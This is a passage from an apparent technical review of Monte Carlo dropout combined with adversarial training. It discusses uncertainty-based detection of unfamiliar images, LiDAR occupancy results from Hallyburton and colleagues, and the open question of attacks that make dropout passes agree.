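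Everett and colleagues kept dropout and changed the training examples. They wanted to catch more unfamiliar images while rejecting at most 1% of ordinary ones. During training, they attacked the epistemic uncertainty of their dropout ensemble and trained it on the resulting images, so that its passes would agree on altered versions of familiar images and disagreement would be a clearer sign of unfamiliar ones. Within the 1% limit, the detection score rose from near 0.5, the score for guessing, to at least 0.75. The unfamiliar images in this test were unaltered, so the result doesn't show how well the ensemble would detect images that an attacker had altered to look familiar.

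### What dropout adds after adversarial training

The RobustBench networks are deterministic and give one fixed answer per image, so the uncertainty span reflects the entropy of their predictions, not disagreement between dropout passes. Ledda and colleagues leave epistemic uncertainty for later work, partly because robust Bayesian models are hard to find.

Some of the protection should carry over to a dropout network. Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so limiting how far an attacker can raise the entropy also limits the mutual information. But high entropy does not guarantee high mutual information, so even if adversarial training keeps a network's entropy high, an attacker could still make all its dropout passes agree.

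Hallyburton and colleagues combined dropout with training on attacked data in their LiDAR system. They trained networks on three datasets containing false points and tested each network on all three. Monte Carlo dropout changed accuracy by at most two percentage points in each of the nine combinations. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted visible cells that are correct with the share of truly visible cells found, fell by 0.02 to 0.03 in six combinations. It rose by 0.04 to 0.06 in the other three, which all used networks trained on scans from a small indoor robot. Dropout added little accuracy on average, though it may have helped the networks trained on those scans.

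The dropout passes also produce an uncertainty map, which the network cannot provide without Monte Carlo dropout. Hallyburton and colleagues found this map most useful when the network had not trained on the attack. After training on false points, the network mapped the area correctly, so there was less need for a warning. An unfamiliar attack might still raise the retrained network's uncertainty, but the researchers give no detection rate for that case. Their attackers also placed false points without trying to make the passes agree.

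Other researchers have trained Bayesian networks adversarially, but Feng and colleagues left such networks out of their main experiments because they were testing whether Bayesian networks are robust without adversarial training. The range of mutual information in a dropout network trained on PGD attacks has yet to be measured against an attacker who averages gradients over many masks and tries to lower the disagreement among their predictions.
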